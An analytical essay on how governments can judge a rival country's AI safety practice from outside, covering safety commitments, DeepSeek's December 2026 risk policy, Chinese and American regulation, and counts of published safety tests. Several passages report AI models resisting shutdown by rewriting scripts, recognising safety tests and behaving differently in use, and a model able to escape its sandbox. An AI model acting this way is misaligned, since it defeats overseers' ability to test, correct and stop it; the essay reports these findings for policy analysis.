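# Judging a rival state's AI safety practice from outside, and the presumption that rivals cut corners

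## What is being judged and what can be seen from outside

An AI developer's safety practice is the work it does to find and reduce dangers in its models, including testing them, training them to behave as intended, building safeguards around them and sometimes holding one back. Foreign governments have a stake in this work because a model trained in one country is used in dozens and may cause harm in any of them. Most leading models come from the United States and China. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, cites a count in which the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and China 24.2%. Neither government can inspect the other's laboratories, so each has to judge the other's safety practice by what it can see from outside.

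An assessor in Washington or Beijing is trying to find out whether the rival tests its strongest models and whether the results change what it does. The first question is about the strongest models because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. The second matters because a laboratory could run every known test and then release the model regardless of the results.

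### Five claims inside "they cut corners"

People who say that a rival cuts corners may mean that its developers promise little, test little, publish little, release models despite bad results, or build models that behave badly. Each of these can be true while the other four are false, as these imaginary developers show.

| Claim | A developer of whom only this claim is true |
|---|---|
| They promise little | It has signed no pledge and written no policy. It tests every model at length, publishes the results and holds back the failures, and its released models behave well. |
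| They test little | It has a long public policy but runs only a few quick checks. It publishes all of them, none came out badly, and the model happens to behave well. |
| They publish little | It has pledged to test, does so for months, and delays a release when the results are bad. Its models behave well. The test reports stay inside the company. |
| They release despite bad results | It has a policy, tests thoroughly and publishes a frank finding that its model can write working cyberattacks. It releases the model anyway. In ordinary use the model refuses such requests, though a determined user could get round the refusals. |
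| Their models behave badly | It promises, tests and publishes, and would have held the model back if the tests had found the fault. They missed it, and in use the model deceives people. |

Real developers are less clear-cut cases, but how they rank can also depend on whether an assessor looks at policies and testing or at harms. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The American company Meta scored higher than China's Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment (D+ against F) and on safety frameworks (C- against D-). But Alibaba scored higher on current harms (C- against D-), an area that includes scores on public safety benchmarks. That area also covers privacy, watermarking and military use, so it is only a rough measure of how models behave.

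The hardest thing to tell from outside is whether a company tests little or only publishes little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency difficult to distinguish from poor practice. Alibaba's F on risk assessment could reflect missing tests or unpublished ones.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models in July 2025: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from the GLM family of Z.ai, then called Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. A foreign reader learns that somebody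 tests Chinese models and sometimes finds problems, but not whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai ran comparable tests of their own, or what any of them did about a high-risk rating.

### The stages of safety work and the traces they leave

Safety work can begin before there is a model to test. Developers can filter the training data to keep the model from learning certain things, for instance by removing papers on dangerous viruses. Bengio and colleagues judge this effective against some unwanted capabilities. Outsiders can see almost none of this filtering, because companies usually say little about their data, partly to protect trade secrets and, in some cases, partly to hide their use of copyrighted material.

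Alignment follows the initial training. It means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, and keeping it correctable. In the standard method, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This can produce both helpful behaviour and flattery. Outsiders can see the results in a released model's answers, and a few companies publish a description of the behaviour they were aiming for.

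An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers also use red teams, who play the attacker and look for ways past the safeguards. Many companies summarise the results in a "model card" or "system card" at release, which is often the most informative document available to an outsider. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

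Some developers let outsiders test their models before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI's testers for GPT-5 included the American and British government institutes. The longest continuous access any tester got was between two and three weeks, and the deepest included a version of the model without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. Access to that version makes the testing much more informative, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell what the model would do if someone removed its safeguards.

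The company then has to decide whether to release the model. Many companies have a frontier safety framework for this, a written policy that states which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and add that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. Anyone can read the policy, but few people see the meeting where it is applied. Shelving a model is the most convincing evidence that test results change decisions, but the public finds out only if the company chooses to disclose it.

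How a model is released determines how much outsiders can test for themselves. If the developer publishes the model's parameters (open weights), anyone can download, run and probe the model. If the company offers it as a hosted service, users send requests to the company's computers, where filters and monitors (service-layer safeguards) stand between them and the model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes these models as widely adopted around the world. The leading American companies mostly don't publish theirs. Chinese testers therefore have to study most of the best American models through the companies' own filters, while American testers can examine many Chinese models directly.

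Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true. An assessor who downloads an open-weight model can do a great deal of evaluation, but cannot verify from the weights alone that the developer tested the model before releasing it, or that a bad result would have stopped the release.

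Three kinds of work leave very few public traces in either country: development, internal use and military use. A model still in development has no users to report its faults. A company may also use a model internally for months, to write code or do research, without selling it. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers may confine some dangerous systems to internal use, which would limit what anyone can learn from testing public products. Military use is even harder to observe, at times even for the developer. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the system had been used. In China, the American government alleges military ties that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny, and public evidence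 does little to settle the dispute.

### Who does the work and who checks it

The American developers that matter most here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the Chinese ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Their safety practices do not divide neatly by country. In the 2026 index, the three failing grades went to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and Z.ai, with a D-, finished ahead of xAI. A verdict on "Chinese" or "American" safety practice averages over companies that differ a good deal, and for some purposes the worst company matters more than the average.

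The US government's AI tester is a small centre inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST, it is industry's main point of contact for testing. It also evaluates Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM series. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-release tests found safety problems, which developers then fixed. This is some of the better public evidence from any country that test results change what developers do.

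By late 2026, an assessor in Beijing would have found less public evidence of American safety testing. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Five weeks later the text was still secret (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In September Kelly relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By November the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). American testing may have continued at full strength throughout, but it would look much the same from Beijing if it had not.

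China has no single equivalent of the American centre. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself the counterpart of the foreign institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. Several of its members do test models, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests check whether a model produces content that embarrasses the state, and others check whether it helps users make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

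Outsiders can identify a country's AI regulators more easily than the effects of their rules. In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees public AI services. In the United States, the Commerce Department has used export controls to suspend a released model, Anthropic's Fable 5, and states such as California have passed disclosure laws.

The remaining outside assessors are independent evaluators, most of whom see only what an ordinary customer sees. METR, an American nonprofit, had rare access when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using material that was not public. Neo Research tests Chinese models from outside. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* features its work and describes a further difficulty: a model that recognises a test may pass it and then behave differently in use.

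### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Because these traces are so patchy, an assessor needs to measure how far each one should move the verdict. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the other is true.

Suppose a woman in a windowless office wonders whether it is raining, and a visitor walks in with a wet umbrella. When it is raining, perhaps 80% of visitors carry a wet umbrella. When it isn't, perhaps 2% do, because it rained earlier. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. If she started with odds of rain of 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), multiplying by 40 gives 10 to 1, or about 91%. If instead the visitor has a dry umbrella in his bag, and he carries it every day whatever the weather, the ratio is 1. Her estimate should then stay at 20%, even though umbrellas make people think of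 rain.

Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. When judging a rival, the rule is mainly useful as a reminder to compare how likely the evidence would be from a careless company and from a careful one, a step people tend to skip. For example, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. A careless company might well ignore the survey, but a careful Chinese company might also ignore a questionnaire from a foreign campaign group, and xAI and Mistral did not answer it either. If careful companies stay silent nearly as often as careless ones, the ratio is close to 1 and the silence is very weak evidence of carelessness, however bad it looks.

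Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI developers, so an assessor has to estimate them by judgement. Rough estimates are still useful, because two assessors who disagree can at least see which of the two probabilities they disagree about.

### Two ways to be wrong

An assessor who trusts a careless rival can leave their own country unprepared for an accident or an attack that better testing abroad would have prevented. Its companies may build products on foreign models that nobody has properly examined, and its diplomats may sign an agreement on mutual restraint that only their own side keeps.

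The opposite error is to distrust a rival that is in fact careful. A country that makes it misses out on joint work on shared dangers and on warnings the rival might have passed on. The error also creates pressure to relax safety at home. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments may feel a sharper trade-off between advancing AI and slowing down for safety if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Companies already reason similarly about competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do. Whether or not a careless rival would justify loosening safety standards, a country that does so in response to a careful one is acting on a mistake. The rival may then notice the looser standards and conclude that the country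 is careless.

Which error is worse depends on the decision. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is careless, *T* the harm from trusting a careless rival and *D* the harm from distrusting a careful one. If the only choice is between trust and distrust, distrust has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *D* / (*T* + *D*). If misplaced trust would do four times as much harm as misplaced distrust, the threshold is one in five. That might suit a decision about running a foreign model inside a power grid. For a decision about whether to drop a round of one's own safety tests, misplaced distrust does more harm and the threshold should be much higher. The threshold already accounts for these harms, so an assessor who also raises *p* because a careless rival would be so dangerous counts the danger twice.

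## Reading safety commitments, company policies and regulations

Written promises are the easiest evidence for a foreign assessor to collect, but a careless developer can produce them almost as easily as a careful one. A promise is much more useful when it names specific actions and gives outsiders a way to check them. For example, a restaurant sign reading "We take food safety seriously" gives customers nothing to check. If the restaurant instead promises that the chef will measure the fridge's temperature every morning, throw out the meat if the fridge is above 5°C, and write each reading on a sheet by the door, customers can look at the sheet for evidence that the chef is doing so.

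An assessor can find out which kind of promise a developer has made by asking six questions:

1. What danger is the promise meant to prevent?
2. How will the developer test for it?
3. What result would be too dangerous (the threshold)?
4. What will the developer do if a model crosses the threshold?
5. Who decides?
6. How could an outsider tell that the developer had broken the promise?

The chef's promise answers all six questions. The chef could still write down false temperatures, so complete answers don't prove that the kitchen is clean, but they let somebody later check the promise against what happened. The last question matters most to a foreign government, which can't use a breach as evidence if nobody outside the company can detect it.

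### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Others joined later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 signatories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

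The signatories' strongest promise was to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. They also promised to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. But each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so one that set its thresholds high enough could keep the promise without ever holding back a model. Each company also chooses who makes these decisions. The law firm Freshfields lists a duty to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks and to give them enough resources.

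Each company had to publish a safety framework, with its thresholds, before a summit in France in early 2025, and this part of the pledge was easy to check. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies failed to publish one. The eight were all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17. A random eight of the 20 would include all three Chinese companies only about 5% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. The three were also young start-ups, which may account for part of the difference.

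The promise to withhold a dangerous model is much harder to check. An outsider could spot a breach only if the company had published both a precise threshold and the test result that crossed it. But Western frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" where they should give a measurable limit.

### The Chinese industry pledges

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teams and alignment checks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the pledge with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. The Chinese signatories promised more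 on data and infrastructure security, and made a specific promise to take safety measures when releasing open-source models.

The pledge had no equivalent of Seoul's red lines, the levels of danger at which a company promises to stop. Singer suggests that the government may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show companies that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on the technology sector. The signatories addressed testing, but the only consequence they promised was to fix problems in good time.

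On the other hand, the Chinese state was more closely involved in this pledge than the US government was in anything American companies had signed. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised it, and CAICT, the ministry's research institute, played a leading role. Singer points out that recommendations and a joint pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary pledge in China may therefore be an early version of a regulation. Because of the ministry's involvement, a company's signature may also reflect what the ministry wanted more than what the company believed.

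CAICT and its partners reissued the pledge in July 2025. The full text, in CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), has seven commitments. Its English title uses both "security" and "safety" because one Chinese word covers both. Signatories now had to name a person responsible for safety and define "realistic" risk baselines, though each company could decide what was realistic. They also promised to red-team models before release. For large models, the priorities were general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet these commitments without testing whether its model helps people make pathogens.

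A new commitment partly closed that gap. Signatories agreed to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. They did not say how much risk would be too much, and none promised to withhold a model. But CAICT said it would check on the companies through disclosures and testing.

Five companies that had not signed in 2024 joined the new version, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek did not, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls its absence conspicuous. But the absence is weak evidence about DeepSeek's safety practice. The company had already signed the earlier version, on which the new one was largely based, and not signing again did not cancel that signature. Either a careful or a careless company might have seen little reason to sign again.

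DeepSeek's record on the original pledge is more informative, though hard to interpret. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing its V3.2 model a year after signing, apparently without any safety testing beforehand. Yet Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a report that DeepSeek had privately evaluated its systems for frontier risks. According to Zhang and colleagues, the evaluations reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks. Outsiders don't know their full scope or timing. Because the signatories never promised to publish test results, outsiders also can't tell whether DeepSeek kept its promise to test, broke it, or kept it only for some models.

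### A framework for others to adopt

Also in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It was much more precise than the industry pledges. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on releasing the model or developing it further.

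The dangers include cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. In biology, one red line is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents. The framework pairs this red line with tests, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which measure knowledge relevant to biological weapons and laboratory research. Applying the red line still requires some judgement, because a textbook also lowers these barriers a little.

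The framework answers the first four questions well. The last two can't be answered yet, because the framework was offered as an example for other developers to adopt, and nobody has made a commitment that they could break. It therefore doesn't prove anything about Chinese companies' practice, but an assessor would also be wrong to dismiss it as a public relations exercise, because the people who wrote it have used it. Most recently, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated risk analysis from the Shanghai laboratory. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory had used the British AI Security Institute's testing software and examined both Chinese and foreign models.

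It would be better evidence of influence if a leading developer adopted the framework's ideas in its own rules, and this happened with version 2.0. DeepSeek refers to that version's red-line categories in the policy it published in December 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

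On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek put a 12-page summary of its systemic risk management policy on its website. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company describes the policy as an internal framework, so outsiders have a summary of rules that DeepSeek applies to itself. The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control.

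*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the most detailed account. For each danger, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It then compares the model with existing models whose weights anyone can download, and with the leading frontier models, which companies mostly offer only as a service. DeepSeek uses this comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

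| Tier | How the model compares in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, risk mitigation, tests without service-layer safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
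| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore be L1 in biology and L3 in hacking, and the hacking result alone would trigger the strictest conditions.

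The boundaries between the tiers move as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at hacking than any model people can download, which makes it L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that is better still, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, though its abilities haven't changed. One reasonable argument for this rule is that releasing a weaker model may do little extra harm when criminals can already download a stronger one. But the rule also lets the least cautious developer in the world weaken the standard DeepSeek has to meet. According to 程, DeepSeek records each model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, so the committee might catch the problem if it acts on that record.

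ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, although red lines are meant to be fixed limits. It also reports that the company has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for its most capable models, so outsiders may learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how wide it is.

DeepSeek is more specific about the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. It requires separate approval for each, because downloaded weights come without the safeguards built into the online service. Every model intended for open release must therefore be tested in all four risk areas without those safeguards, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

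The ethics committee makes the decisions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases, which protects the testers from some pressure. But the committee includes people whose teams want to ship the product, and foreign readers will not see how anyone voted.

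DeepSeek promises not to go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It may then suspend the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

A few days earlier, outsiders had received partial evidence of how a DeepSeek model would fare. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested. DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment, with the payment agreed in advance and no right to change or veto the findings. If DeepSeek's own comparisons gave the same result, the model would be L1 throughout and would not face the strictest conditions.

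Yet in Concordia AI's tests, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without external safeguards, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often recognised tests of this kind. Still, the case shows a weakness in the tiers, since a model can be less capable than its competitors and still behave worse than its developer would like. For an L1 model, catching such behaviour depends on how demanding the ordinary safety assessment is, and the published accounts give little detail about that.

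DeepSeek has at least made one kind of breach easy to see. Its model cards must now include a statement that the company evaluated the model under the policy, along with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for the release. Anyone can point out the broken promise if the next model is released without that statement. If the statement is false, outside testers can run the downloaded weights and may be able to show that the results are wrong, though it will be harder to show that DeepSeek never ran the tests.

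### What the Chinese state requires

A reader of government rules can also ask whether a rule is binding, and whether it deals with the content that models produce or with frontier dangers such as weapons and loss of control. The claims that China strictly regulates AI and that it ignores catastrophic risk may both be true, because they may be based on different documents.

| Document | Legal force | Main concern |
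|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding | Political content, discrimination, users' rights, reliability |
| Basic security standard for generative AI services (2025) | Recommended standard | 31 risks, mostly of the same kinds |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) | Guidance | A wide range of risks, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
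| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | Catastrophic risks from the largest developers' models |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |

Under the Interim Measures, a company that offers the public a generative model capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must register it with the Cyberspace Administration and, before release, pass a security assessment. Zhang and colleagues explain that the provider has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably transparent and reliable. The assessment is a real limit on what Chinese developers can release. But a model could pass by declining to criticise the Communist Party and still help a user plan a cyberattack.

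Careful and careless companies both have to register their public models, so registration is almost no evidence of whether a company tests for frontier dangers (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The requirement also applies to public services, not to models that a company uses only internally.

Regulators might look for more than the written rules require. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) suggests that companies would probably tell regulators informally about a very dangerous capability before releasing a model. One of its contributors observes that the Chinese government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model, was apparently released without close scrutiny. An assessor in Washington cannot rule out private conversations between companies and regulators, but should not treat that possibility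 as evidence that a model was tested.

The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses frontier dangers much more directly. A national standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency centre, CNCERT, published version 2.0 in September 2025. It covers the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the misuse of open-source models and the loss of human control, and it includes preventing loss of control among its principles. It also proposes grading risks by what a system is used for, how widely it is used and how intelligent it is. The framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

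Guidance can still matter, because TC260 also writes standards and used the framework as a foundation for them. The first question about version 3.0, dated September 2026, is whether developers must do anything as a result of it. Version 2.0 already named the gravest dangers, so a longer list would add much less than a duty to test for those dangers before release.

Other Chinese documents also show that officials are aware of AI risks. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing measures mainly target content and ordinary security harms. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and publish safety policies.

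### American laws and company policies

An assessor in Beijing who reads American rules finds nearly the reverse. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI and no national counterpart to China's registration system. But ChinaTalk describes a "de facto" preapproval regime for frontier models, which the White House set up after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how much damage a model could do by hacking. Such an informal regime is hard to judge from its text, because very little of it may be written down.

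California has gone further than Beijing on frontier dangers. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required each large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take if a model crosses a threshold. They have 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

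These laws require a company to follow its safety framework, but they let the company write the framework itself. A company can comply with a weak framework, or replace a demanding one with an easier one. Because frameworks can be replaced, an assessor needs to keep the old versions and compare them with the new ones.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example of a company promise that once had force and later lost some of it. Published in September 2023, it was the first frontier safety framework. It set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for autonomous AI research, and required stronger protections if a model crossed one. The policy helped to predict what Anthropic did in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached such a threshold and activated the stricter protections as a precaution.

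The policy also committed Anthropic to pausing model development if safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, citing collective action problems. Such a problem arises when everyone would gain if all acted, but anyone who acts alone bears the burden without getting most of the benefit. A company that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier while the danger from its competitors remains.

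That reason may be sincere and even correct, but the change still weakened Anthropic's answer to the fourth question, on consequences. The policy director of METR, which helped develop the original policy, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic AI risks. He also worried that giving up clear yes-or-no thresholds would let the danger grow in steps too small for anyone to object to.

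Washington should expect Beijing to notice that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. If a Chinese company had withdrawn such a promise because American companies might not pause, many American readers would have taken this as proof that the promise was never serious. The same standard has to apply to Anthropic. Under that standard, the withdrawal is evidence that competition may lead a company to drop a promise, but only weak evidence about how much testing the company does.

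Later events that year make the text look even less reliable as a guide to conduct. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safety work, and that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. A reader who saw only Anthropic's February revision would probably not have predicted the delay. Someone who relies on a company's written commitments can therefore miss a slowdown it never promised as well as a broken promise to stop.

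### How far a text should move the verdict

A detailed policy is good evidence that the people who wrote it know about the dangers. Few people would think of testing a model without its external filters unless they understood that anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The policy is much weaker evidence that the company will spend money on the tests or accept a bad result. Ignorance of the dangers and indifference to them therefore need separate estimates.

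Suppose an assessor thinks a company is equally likely to be unaware of frontier dangers, aware but careless, or aware and careful. The company then publishes a policy as detailed as DeepSeek's. The assessor guesses that an unaware company would do this 2% of the time, an aware but careless one 30% and a careful one 50%. On these guesses, the chance that the company is unaware falls from 33% to about 2%. The chance that it is careful rises to 61%, but the chance that it is aware and careless also rises slightly, to 37%.

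The figures are invented, and a more suspicious assessor would raise the 30%. If careless companies that know the dangers are just as likely to publish such a policy as careful ones, reading it doesn't help an assessor tell them apart. The next DeepSeek model card might help, because it will have to contain test results that outsiders can compare with their own.

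## Counting published safety tests and interpreting silence

Few Chinese models have come with safety results that outsiders could check. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the main figures. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). For nine of those (1.1% of the 857), the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 fell in neither group, perhaps because their developers had published something about safety that SemiAnalysis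 couldn't tie to one model.

*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), published by the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that sixteen models got their results after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. Only four of the nine documents available at launch covered how the model behaves. Three documents included tests for cyberattack capabilities or biological risks, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation of that kind.

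The count shows that these companies published very little, but it doesn't directly measure how much they tested. The press was less careful about this, and SecurityLab claimed in its headline that China was throwing out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. In the headline of *Reuters* (2026), its summary of the Reuters report, the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ claimed that Chinese companies were hiding the truth about their safety tests. These are different faults, since a company can't hide the results of tests it never ran, and the count is consistent with either.

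### How SemiAnalysis counted

According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model from tests of harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). This definition is broad enough that a toxicity score counts as much as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but it excludes anonymous results, including most of those from CAICT.

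The larger problem is what to count as a release. If a company publishes a model in seven sizes, each in a basic and a chat version, counting every version gives 14 releases. A thorough safety report on the largest chat version would still leave 13 without a result, even if the smallest are too weak to be dangerous. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, so the 857 very probably include many small models and minor variants.

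As a rough calculation, suppose only one release in ten was a distinct and important model, and all the published results belonged to those models. The share with a result would rise from 3.6% to 36%, but the share with a result at launch would rise only to about 10%. Even under assumptions this favourable to the companies, most important models would have had no published results at launch.

The figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also suggest that small variants aren't the whole explanation. SecurityLab reports that 93% of reasoning models had no published results, compared with 95% of all releases. Reasoning models include many of the developers' most capable products, so the gap should have been much wider if companies had been reporting on their important models and skipping the minor ones. This is only a partial check, since reasoning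 models come in small versions too.

Pooling almost six years of releases also hides any recent change. A company that published nothing in 2022 and reported on every major model in 2026 would still have a low percentage overall. The September cut-off excludes some of the most relevant disclosures, including Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also excludes MiniMax's M4. MiniMax said M4 could chain software flaws to escape a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and attack the company's own infrastructure, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences and kept some capabilities out of the public version.

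For an assessor who cares mainly about the strongest models, the report's most useful finding, relayed by ПРАЙМ, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Small variants can't distort this finding as they could a percentage, because one qualifying model from any of the nine companies would have refuted it. The bar is high, since a company that published good tests in only two of the three areas would still fail.

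### Whether American companies would do better

SemiAnalysis contrasts the Chinese record with that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which publish reports on dangerous capabilities. The contrast is real, but it compares the most open American companies with all the releases of nine Chinese ones. A fair comparison would apply the same method to American developers, including xAI and Meta, and count every small open-weight model and minor update from Google and Meta. The American percentage would probably be higher than 3.6%, but it could be much lower than the reputation of the top three suggests.

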